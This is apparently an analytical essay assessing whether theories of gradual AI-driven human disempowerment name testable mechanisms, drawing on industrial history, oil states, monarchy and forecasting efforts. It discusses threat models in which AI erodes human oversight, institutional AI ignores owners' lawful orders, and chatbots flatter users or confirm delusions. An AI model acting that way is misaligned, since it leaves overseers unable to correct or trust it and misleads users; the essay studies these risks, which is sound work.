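The three also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI's benefits. If AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they say, the next question is how to test drugs faster. Someone who believes in gradual decline would want to know which of these obstacles also give people control. A drug trial, for example, is slow partly because doctors, patients and regulators can each stop it.

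### How well do the old cases transfer?

Before history can support any forecast about AI, somebody has to choose which history. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. Other writers count different things:

| Past cases | Number | What happened |
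|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture (Alexander) | About 100 | None killed humanity |
| More intelligent human species replacing earlier ones (Alexander) | About 12 | The earlier species died out each time |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions (*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*) | 2 | Long harm, then great benefit |
| Vaccines, sanitation and infection control (the same post) | 3 | Benefit almost from the start |

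The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had killed everybody. This problem doesn't apply to a gradual loss of control, which people would survive at least for a time. But someone who wants to use the row against accounts of gradual decline would have to count how often an invention made some group lose its influence, and that count would include the handloom weavers.

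Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, gives a better reason for choosing among precedents. He thinks AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity, and such technologies have usually transformed societies gradually and unevenly. But if AI eventually replaces human labor in most kinds of work, the closest parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The choice of precedent therefore depends on a prediction about AI and labor, and people can't settle a disagreement about that prediction by citing the precedent.

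*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) accepts the comparison with industrialization but draws a gloomy conclusion from it. It argues that agriculture worsened health and shortened lives for around ten thousand years, and that the harmful phase of industrialization lasted about a century. In the mid-nineteenth century, deaths rose in crowded British towns, especially among children, until better sanitation began to help. The writer gives two-to-one odds that, if AI leads to a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did more harm than good for a while.

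The post overstates the harm of industrialization when it claims that the vast majority of those immediately affected were worse off. British wage records don't support that claim. One commenter objected that deadly big cities dated back to Roman times and that child labor was also old, so some of the evils of the factory era existed before factories. The writer also extended the list of bad transitions by asking ChatGPT whether each could plausibly have hurt most people at first, and acknowledges that this was a leading question.

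Cowen wrote that anyone redoing world history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", which is easy to say for people who inherited the benefits. A weaver who lost half his income by 1820 might not have made the same bargain, and most weavers did not live to see the better wages of the late nineteenth century. A forecast of decades of lost influence could therefore be correct even if everything turned out well afterward, though Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent.

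Speed makes the comparison even harder. If harmful phases shrank from ten thousand years to one hundred, the same ratio would make the next one last a single year. The writer half-seriously suggests something similar, but two cases can't establish a trend. A shorter transition could also be worse because it would leave less time to respond. Nineteenth-century Britain took decades to pass effective factory laws and build schools and sewers. Kishtainy notes that governments now have policy tools that the early nineteenth century lacked, but that they have so far left most choices about AI to companies. He says the result depends on political will, and gradual-decline accounts predict that it will weaken.

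### What could an Englishman have done in 1780?

Even a correct forecast may be useless to the person who makes it. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel distinguished importance from leverage. The Industrial Revolution was enormously important, but it isn't obvious that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to improve today's world. To have leverage, he would have needed to find an outcome that was not yet settled, that would last once it was, and whose effects he could foresee.

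When pressed in the 2020 interview about what such a person might have tried, Garfinkel suggested influencing which countries industrialized first, or speeding up growth. He doubted that either would have worked, because Britain's lead had faded within two centuries and one person could probably have done little to change the country's institutions.

That standard is very demanding because it requires foreseeable effects more than two hundred years later. An Englishman who only wanted to spare his grandchildren some of the harm could have campaigned for Smith's parish schools or for limits on the work of small children. For either campaign, he needed to know what factory work did to people, but he didn't need to foresee electricity.

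Garfinkel also discussed when to begin. An ancient Greek who noticed that some fish give electric shocks was far too early to influence power stations. But people who start early face less competition and can frame an issue before it becomes political. His interviewer, Howie Lempel, said that scientists in the 1970s agreed on rules for genetic engineering well before it had large effects. According to Lempel, some of those rules lasted, but others became outdated, and some dangerous experiments were not covered. The scientists knew what they were worried about because they were already moving genes between organisms in their laboratories.

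Despite his doubts, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. He thought few other causes offered even a plausible way of affecting the far future, and in 2018 he estimated fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term risks. His argument justifies research by a small number of people, but it would not justify a law that affected everybody.

A calculation shows why optimism differs from doing nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will weaken citizens' influence and do $1 trillion of harm. A government is considering a law that would tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, at a cost of $20 billion. The law would halve the harm if citizens lost influence by becoming poor, but increase it by half if they lost influence by coming to depend on a state that didn't need them. The government thinks the two causes are equally likely.

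If the government passes the law now, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and it has wasted the $20 billion cost. If it first learns which mechanism is at work, it can pass the law only in the good case, where the law saves 10 percent of $500 billion, or $50 billion, for a net gain of $30 billion. The good case happens half the time, so the average gain is $15 billion, and the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the research. These numbers are invented, but whenever the right policy depends on the mechanism, an outline can justify an inquiry well before it can justify the policy.

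Real proposals have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market. Roger fears that a few people will end up with all the power, and this policy could cause that. The AI Futures Project replies that it wants rules for large companies and treaties between countries, not a ban on open models that leaves companies alone.

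Some measures make sense under several mechanisms, so governments can adopt them earlier. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tests policies against five scenarios and recommends twenty that do well in all of them. In November 2025, members of the "AI 2027" team joined Kapoor and Narayanan to write *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Their shared recommendations include openness from AI developers, independent audits and improving governments' ability to track what AI can do. People who disagree about how AI will develop can support these measures, partly because they would help show who is right.

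Monitoring still requires some idea of how a technology will cause change, because somebody has to decide what to record. A clerk in 1780 who had heard only that machines would transform England would not have known whether to count looms, wages or voters. The cotton spinners who petitioned Parliament could have told him to record who owned the machines.

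## Do accounts of gradual AI-driven decline name mechanisms that can be checked?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes many trends that someone could track today, from workers' share of income to the complexity of new laws. To pass the four-part test, each mechanism also needs steps that lead in a stated direction, something that would block it, and an observation that would be less likely under a rival account.

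Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labor and thinking. They suspect that this need matters more than voting does, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even governments that robbed and killed their subjects on a huge scale needed people to grow food and carry weapons, which limited how badly they could treat the population as a whole. AI could remove that limit. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy while the economy around them grows.

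The claim has two main rivals. One is adaptation, in which people move into new work as they did after earlier inventions. The other is concentration, in which most people lose influence but a few gain much more. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups take power, prefers the second. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the account either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Many observations that would count against adaptation would fit concentration just as well as they would fit a loss of control by everybody.

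### Workers and owners

People do most of the producing and most of the buying in the American economy. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of it for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people, but AI may eventually do almost any mental work, including the new jobs displaced workers would have moved into. Employers would switch to AI because it is cheap to copy, can run around the clock and is not subject to most of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. Firms and students would also stop paying for training in skills AI seemed likely to acquire, which would speed up the change.

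The effect would stop if there were enough work that AI couldn't do, or that customers wanted a person to do. Wages are a poor early test, because in the paper's simplified projection they rise for some time and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Labor's share of income is a better test, and it makes this part of the account checkable. Under this account, the share should fall most in the industries that hand the most work to AI, whereas if workers adapt, it should recover as they find new jobs.

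But a fall in labor's share doesn't mean humans in general have lost anything. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. AI then takes over all the work, and output rises to 1,000. Workers now get nothing, but the owners, who are also people, get all 1,000. This is why Roger asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Davidson makes the same argument and adds that even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that their pay would fall to about the cost of running them. Governments could also tax that pay heavily and give the money to people.

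Kulveit answered Davidson with several ways in which ownership could fail:

- **New companies.** In a fast-changing economy, it is hard to own a share of everything, and the biggest gains may go to firms that outsiders can't invest in.
- **Property rights.** Owners depend on a state to enforce their claims. If people have no wages to fall back on, they depend on it much more.
- **Income in name only.** Officials have collected customs in the English monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a large say in how to spend the money and now has almost none.

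A colleague who replied on Kulveit's behalf explained why wages matter to the second point. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good argument that people without wages are more exposed to theft or a change of policy. The colleague's other example, that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, was weaker. Another reader pointed out that the same rules would also keep out AI investors. Such rules favor the few people who can invest, so this example is again about concentration.

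One of the paper's authors told Roger that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. Roger agreed but noted that companies still pay them, and that rich shareholders can spend the money on whatever they like. Roger seems right, since shareholders have rarely lost their dividends because they didn't know how a company works.

Competition doesn't obviously cause owners to lose their wealth either. It gives them a reason to stop supervising AI systems, since a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But an owner can stop supervising a system and still own what it earns. Owners lose their wealth only if the system, or the institution that runs it, then keeps the proceeds. Evidence of this would be owners trying and failing to withdraw profits or change what an AI-run company does. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate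 decisions AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised, but both figures could rise while owners stayed in charge.

### Did owning the land save the aristocrats?

Landed aristocrats, whom Duvenaud cites as people who missed out on new wealth, are the main historical evidence that owners can lose out. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that factories and railways needed enormous investments, so aristocrats seemed well placed to own the new economy too. But within one or two centuries they had become minor figures in most industrial countries.

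Millidge gives several reasons. Capital changed form, and factories could earn and grow far more than farmland. Most of the growth came from a few new firms, so investors who spread their money across established businesses missed it. Lenders couldn't tell which firms would succeed, so they couldn't charge each one what its success would be worth. An entrepreneur could borrow enough for one mill, repay the loan and build the next mill from the profits, without giving the lender a share.

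These are real mechanisms, and the fall in rent's share of British income between 1770 and 1860 fits them. But the decline was slow. By the historian W. D. Rubinstein's count, landowners still made up about half of Britain's richest people around 1880, shortly before cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Some aristocrats also profited from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family turned fields outside London into Mayfair and Belgravia.

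One reader objected to Millidge that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that most of the old landowning class has vanished and that people notice only the families that survived. In Britain, at least, the nobility's decline resembles relative disempowerment more than ruin, because many members of the House of Lords remained wealthy after the House lost its veto over most legislation in 1911.

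A larger problem with the comparison to AI is that aristocrats lost ground to manufacturers and workers who had ambitions of their own. Another of Millidge's readers imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who owned, say, 80 percent of the capital also had the complete loyalty of 80 percent of the industrialists and workers. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their share. The precedent shows that capital alone doesn't protect its owners from rivals, so anyone who applies it to humanity as a whole has to explain why AI systems, or the institutions that use them, would act as rivals.

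### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a process of selection, in which songs, recipes, customs and beliefs compete for people's attention and survive if people pass them on. Many harmful ideas spread too, but they depend on human followers. The Shakers, for example, are a Christian sect that forbids sex and so has to keep recruiting. They had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

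If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume most culture, an ideology could keep spreading among machines after it had ruined its human followers. Selection could also favor material that AI systems find easy to understand and reproduce. Change might come too fast for people to develop cultural "antibodies", such as the suspicion with which most people now treat spam.

Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on text that included these stories. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in a model from a different company. This illustrates how machines can preserve a cultural pattern, but Sydney spread in the first place because people found it fascinating. Companies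 now usually adjust their models to prevent such behavior, which has largely stopped it.

Davidson expects human demand to be a more general obstacle, because AI companies have to make what people want if people keep their money. He also expects people who fall for harmful content to visibly do badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence American political debate and even Elon Musk's views, though the people in India and Pakistan who run them have very little money. Davidson answered that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power and influence, and that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture.

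A reader of the exchange suggested that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, because few writers on their own side were as witty, and that AI could remove that scarcity. Even if groups that favor human control paid for only 1 percent of AI-written content, that might be enough to produce material as entertaining as the other side's, and people could choose what they preferred. If so, the amount of AI-made content matters much less than whether people can find alternatives to it.

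The share of culture that AI produces is a weak test, since it could rise under any of the accounts. A better test would be whether a harmful belief or habit keeps spreading where AI systems pass it on but fades where people have to pass it on themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the steps needed to derive that test, but they don't establish that machine selection would be stronger than human demand, so this mechanism passes only in part.

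### States that don't need their citizens

The argument about the state is more concrete. States depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. If companies' AI systems produce most of the income, a government can tax the companies and has less reason to keep its citizens productive. If machines do the policing, there are no officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems draft and interpret laws, citizens may need to use a machine to find out what the rules are. Elections could continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring the voters.

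Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted rights because they needed money and soldiers. Some later cases fit, such as Britain giving the vote to nearly all men in 1918 after conscripting millions of them. But a state that needs its citizens may also try harder to control them. The paper cites the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who found that governments often expanded primary schools after civil wars and uprisings to teach obedience.

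The best available test comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. They can buy support without collecting much tax, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this to AI and calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Saudi citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, but they have no elected national parliament. So far, they have lost little materially by having so little political influence.

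Researchers disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship, one part of what they call the resource curse:

| Study | What it compared | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Ross, 2001 | 113 countries, 1971–1997 | Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even allowing for income and other differences |
| Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011 | Countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800 | Oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic over time |
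| Jørgen Andersen and Ross, 2014 | The data that Haber and Menaldo had used | Oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s |

Haber and Menaldo's method addresses an important objection to Ross's first study, that countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Andersen and Ross made a good point in reply, that foreign companies took much of the profit before the 1970s, so many governments were not yet living on oil money. This fits the mechanism, because the effect appeared when the revenue reached the state. But they proposed the date after seeing the data, and other things changed in the 1970s too.

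Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can also help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich fear voters less when the government can pay for benefits with oil money instead of taxing the rich. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela was also an oil-rich democracy for decades, but it later became a dictatorship. Elections and courts that exist before the money arrives may stop oil from weakening democracy, but they don't always.

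The Gulf states raise a problem for the core claim. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. The economy needs their labor far more than it needs the citizens', yet the citizens get the benefits and the foreigners can be sent home. Being useful evidently doesn't protect workers unless they can also withhold their labor without losing everything. Rulers may also look after people whose labor they don't need if they fear unrest. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI surveillance and robot soldiers would reduce that fear. This is a reasonable extension of their mechanism, but it can't be tested on oil states.

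On balance, the evidence modestly supports the claim that a state responds less to most people when it stops depending on them. The claim can be checked because it names its steps and what could block them, and because adaptation makes the predicted change less likely. But royal families and ruling parties usually controlled the oil revenue, and none of these rulers lost power to the oil industry itself. This is much closer to what Davidson and Roger expect from AI.

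### Kings who reigned but did not rule

Davidson asked how the people at the top would lose power, since only a few dozen people might control the leading states and AI companies. Kulveit doubted that such people have that much control over their institutions. The British government does many things in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide them. A president or chief executive may keep the title while the institution's AI systems serve its budget, growth or survival.

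A reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and Louis XVI was guillotined in 1793. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these three. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender elsewhere, which is much closer to the familiar story of sudden takeover.

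The objection is largely right that the English monarchy lost its supremacy through violence, but much of the later decline was peaceful. After 1689 a king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. When William IV dismissed his government in 1834, the voters did not give its replacement a majority, and he had to take the old ministers back within months. Parliament had won control of the money and the army through violence, and over the next century and a half that control gradually made the monarch's formal powers meaningless.

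The history of the English monarchy supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast its power. But Charles I and James II noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it, so the history doesn't show that rulers fail to notice the loss. Parliament was also made up of people who wanted the king's power for themselves. If officials or executives took over from a president in the same way, humans would still be in control. The account requires AI-run institutions to take Parliament's role without any group of people behind them, and monarchy offers no example of that.

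### Would loyal AI systems protect people?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubts that everyone would lose power if each AI system were loyal to the person it served and loyalty barely reduced performance. He argues that people could ask their systems where a proposed change would lead. Shareholders and officials would not knowingly approve an arrangement that removed them, and selfishness would be enough to make them refuse it, even without cooperating with anyone. He thinks power could become extremely unequal and many people could die in conflicts, but that some humans would stay in charge. He also thinks keeping everyone else alive would be cheap, since feeding the world costs about 1 percent of its economic output.

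Kulveit replied that companies and governments will develop and use AI more than individuals will. Their systems will serve the institution, as even powerful leaders often do. He saw a dilemma for the American government. If its AI systems are loyal to the state, no particular human has real power over them, but if they are loyal to the president, the country has become a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also expects disempowerment by default even if developers solve alignment, because people would keep voluntarily giving AI systems more power.

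The dilemma leaves out shared control. A state's AI systems could answer to a legislature, courts and several officials at once, as a human civil service does. This arrangement might fail, but a prediction that it will needs a reason. Greenblatt said that most people in power would refuse to put an AI system in charge of an organization if it were loyal to the organization's mission and to nobody in it, because the move would be so obviously disempowering.

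David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, answered with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and the team with more power after a week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will win and that its humans will lose control.

Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and whether B's disadvantage would continue or happen just once. Suppose the teams start with equal power, and B's insistence on human control halves its power once. B then has a third of the total, and keeps that share if both teams grow at the same rate afterward. If human control instead reduces B's power relative to A by 5 percent every week, B has less than 7 percent of the total after a year. Krueger's result holds only if B's disadvantage continues or only one team can survive.

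Krueger expects that checking whether an AI system is safe will remain expensive and that reckless competitors will skip it. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* similarly predicts that the teams that pull ahead will be those that start out powerful and act recklessly. That could happen, but it would initially benefit reckless people. They would lose control only if the systems they had failed to check turned out to be disloyal, so Davidson is right that the argument depends on misalignment.

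David Duvenaud was more cautious. He suspected that loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require cooperation, such as an arms race, because better diplomats could find either a settlement or cleverer ways to threaten one another. He compared humans to monkeys whose forest lies beside a growing city. Some humans loyally represent the monkeys, but companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell. Duvenaud said he wasn't certain whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Researchers could start to study this by giving negotiators AI advisers of different ability and measuring how often they reach agreements that last.

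People may also not want honest advice. Trying to make the best case for a view he doubted, Davidson imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their products. In his scenario, customers prefer systems that flatter them and help them get ahead of other people. Companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. A minority keeps using honest systems, but it holds little of the wealth, and other people take its warnings as insults. In the end, AI systems that never sought power control nearly everything and use it for things of no value to anyone.

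This story is close to the caricature that Roger had wanted, although a critic wrote it. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. He guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite loyal AI were about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. His story suggests a way to test Greenblatt's argument, which implies that people with a lot to lose should seek out honest systems and act on their warnings. The argument would be seriously weakened if these people kept paying for systems that flatter them even after losing influence as a result.

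The competition mechanism therefore partly meets the test. It has steps, a direction and clear conditions that would block it, such as enforceable treaties or cheap safety checks, but nobody has shown that the disadvantage of keeping humans in control would keep accumulating. The further claim that owners and rulers lose power even with loyal AI has not been worked out in detail.

### Do the losses reinforce one another?

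Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people might hope would limit damage, such as voters restraining companies or an independent culture restraining the state, can also spread it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacement easier, and then earn more.

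Even a remedy such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could shift the problem, because citizens would depend on officials instead of employers. Davidson proposed that the state instead give people capital once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that officials wouldn't have to decide every year whether to pay them. That would probably help, although a later government could still seize the investments.

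Davidson also asked why the connections between economies, states and cultures should make things worse, since all three serve people fairly well now and could help keep one another that way. One of the paper's authors replied that they could reinforce one another in either direction, and worried most that people would come to believe in handing power to AI as fast as possible. The reply fairly describes a danger but doesn't explain why decline is more likely.

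A feedback loop can also level off. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss in the economy or politics causes a loss half as large in the other. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20, so the decline stops short of complete disempowerment. If each loss instead causes one that is 10 percent larger, the losses are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and they keep growing until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate that would help anyone choose between these two cases.

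Jedlička adds that people may resist before the losses grow large, because they respond to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done. A rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing work or political influence could lead to strikes, new parties or violent conflict while AI is still fairly weak. Jedlička thinks the account by Kulveit and colleagues shows society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since they ask why people wouldn't organize and answer that AI could help states predict and suppress protest. They also propose limiting AI's autonomy and taxing its revenue, but expect companies and countries to evade these measures if compliance is expensive.

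The order of the losses would affect whether people could resist them. If AI makes protest ineffective before most people have lost their jobs, resistance may come too late. If the jobs go first, governments will face angry citizens while they still need human police. The paper doesn't commit to either order. A forecaster could explain which loss has to come first for the rest to follow without giving dates. Until somebody does so, or estimates how strongly one loss causes another, the claim that the losses reinforce one another until they become permanent is only an outline of a mechanism.

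### Christiano's measurable goals

Christiano's mechanism is narrower and easier to check. Machine learning makes institutions better at pursuing goals they can measure, so they neglect related goals that they can't. Something similar already happens without AI. In Kentucky in the early 1990s, fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test that officials used to judge schools, but barely changed on a national test. Teachers had apparently raised scores on one exam more than they had improved reading.

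An AI version would show the same pattern. After an organization adopted the technology, its official scores would improve, while an independent measure of what people wanted would stay flat or get worse. If AI made the organization better at its job, both should improve. Independent checks could block the effect, and so could managers who abandon a bad system, as Dantzig abandoned his diet. The mechanism can therefore be checked within a single organization. It doesn't yet explain why a whole society would be unable to correct the error, which is what Clarke tried to explain.

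### Which mechanisms pass?

| Mechanism | What would block it | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers, whose share of income falls | Work that AI can't do or that customers want from people | The share falls most where firms use AI most, and doesn't recover | Passes, but also fits concentration |
| States listen less to citizens they don't need | Strong elections and courts; fear of revolt | Officials respond less to citizens as revenue shifts from their work to AI | Passes, but also fits concentration |
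| Measurable goals crowd out others | Independent checks; managers who drop bad systems | Official scores improve and independent measures don't | Passes within an organization |
| Culture stops serving people | Human demand and good alternatives | Harmful ideas keep spreading through AI but fade among people | Passes in part |
| Competition removes human control | Treaties; cheap safety checks | Organizations that keep human control go on losing ground | Passes in part |
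| Owners and rulers lose power despite loyal AI | Honest advice; shared control over AI systems | Owners and rulers give lawful orders that their institutions' AI systems ignore | Outline |
| Losses reinforce one another until they are permanent | Early resistance; reforms that restore influence | Each loss causes a larger one elsewhere | Outline |

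## What has been measured so far, and could it count against these accounts?

Researchers have begun to measure some of what gradual-decline accounts describe, including lost jobs, labor's share of income and how far people defer to chatbots. Most of these measurements would be much the same if AI caused only ordinary social problems, meaning harm that institutions notice and eventually correct. A measurement also settles little if believers in decline would not have counted the opposite result against their view. Many of the figures measure how much people use AI or earn from it, while the accounts are about who is in control.

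*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses the possibility that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing their influence over where civilization goes. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic way to get that influence back. People routinely hand decisions to doctors, pilots and accountants and can still replace them, so a rise in automation doesn't show that anyone has lost control.

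### An index that has not appeared

In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that one of his co-authors, the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He didn't say what it would contain. He thought it very hard to measure a claim such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests", because somebody has to define what a group wants and then work out what would have happened without that group's influence. If pensioners want higher pensions and get them, for example, they may have had influence, or pensions may have been going up anyway.

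The index does not seem to have come out. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, which covered how quickly society adopts AI, readiness for very capable AI by 2030, and threats to American democracy.

A disempowerment index might work like the democracy index, which combined forecasts on 153 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. One question was whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Forecasters gave that a 3.5 percent chance, and the index rises when such probabilities rise. Metaculus fixes the questions in advance, and events eventually answer them, but until then the index measures what forecasters expect. If "Gradual Disempowerment" persuaded more forecasters, a disempowerment index could rise even if no government had changed how it worked.

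Duvenaud is also helping to train a language model only on text written up to about 1930. The plan is to have it forecast newspaper headlines from 1940, see how much probability it gives to the real ones, and improve the method before using it to forecast the 2030s. This would test the forecasting method, not gradual decline, but it could help with claims that nobody knows how to express as a number.

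### Thresholds for "administrative disempowerment"

At least one published question does set thresholds in advance. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled forecasters from May 2022 to October 2023. They looked for early events that would say the most about whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. One result was Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* The answer is yes if credible sources report that AI systems have done any one of these things in some country:

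| Area | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Money | Kept at least 1 percent of people from some or all of their assets for a year, or domestic owners from assets worth 0.5 percent of GDP |
| Voting | Kept at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy out of a national election |
| Travel | Restricted the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for three months |
| Internet | Restricted legal internet access for more than 10 percent of people for three months |
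| Homes and jobs | Legally barred more than 5 percent of citizens from certain housing or work for a year |

A handful of traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance at 34 percent. On Metaculus' version of the question, the forecast was 7.9 percent in early 2025, based on sixteen forecasts, but neither figure deserves much weight.

The thresholds are clear, but they would often measure the wrong thing. The answer would be yes if bank software wrongly locked enough accounts, even if a court later ordered the bank to unlock them. It would also be yes if a dictator used AI to cancel enough opponents' passports, which is concentration of power. But it would be no for a country where everyone banks, votes and travels freely while officials sign whatever AI systems draft. One Manifold user complained that the criteria were far from what most people would mean by the term. Gradual-decline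 accounts also predict very little by 2030, so a no would not count against them.

Other projects measure related things. The *Labor Automation Tournament* on Metaculus has 93 questions, including labor's share of American income in 2030 and 2035, but these are about work and income rather than control. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is closer to measuring control, since it proposes combining several measures of the power that different groups hold over AI. However, because it compares groups with one another, it would detect some people gaining power at others' expense more easily than everyone losing it.

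### Testing the people who supervise

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects to measuring disempowerment by AI adoption alone. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may still decide what the company builds, and many people would call that useful. The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. It also considers mathematical measures of how much a person can bring about, but warns that someone who holds a remote control for the universe without knowing what the buttons do has little power.

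Its best suggestion is a test for rubber-stamping. Suppose officials at a benefits office approve 99 percent of an AI system's decisions. The system may nearly always be right, or the officials may not be reading the decisions. An investigator could slip in 50 wrong decisions that the officials ought to flag. They are supervising the system if they catch 45, but not if they catch only five. A commenter added that such tests mostly cover errors somebody thought of, and miss officials who see a problem but keep quiet because they fear liability. An investigator would therefore also have to follow what happened after an official raised the alarm.

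The post sets no threshold, and one bad result wouldn't separate the two views, because bored supervisors miss errors in ordinary software too. If the problem is ordinary, the office should be able to retrain its staff or slow the system down, and the catch rate should recover. If competition is removing human control, offices that take the time to check should keep falling behind their competitors, and the catch rate should continue to drop. A recovery across many organizations would count against the decline account.

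### One and a half million conversations

The largest study of disempowerment so far is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment".

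The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Because transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, the researchers mostly rated the potential for each of these. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, the potential is moderate if the chatbot endorses a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion, such as belief in a government plot, or supplies invented information. For value judgments, it is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot. For actions, it is severe if the user hands over many decisions in several parts of life.

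Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 percent. If we include moderate cases, the rate was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent for software.

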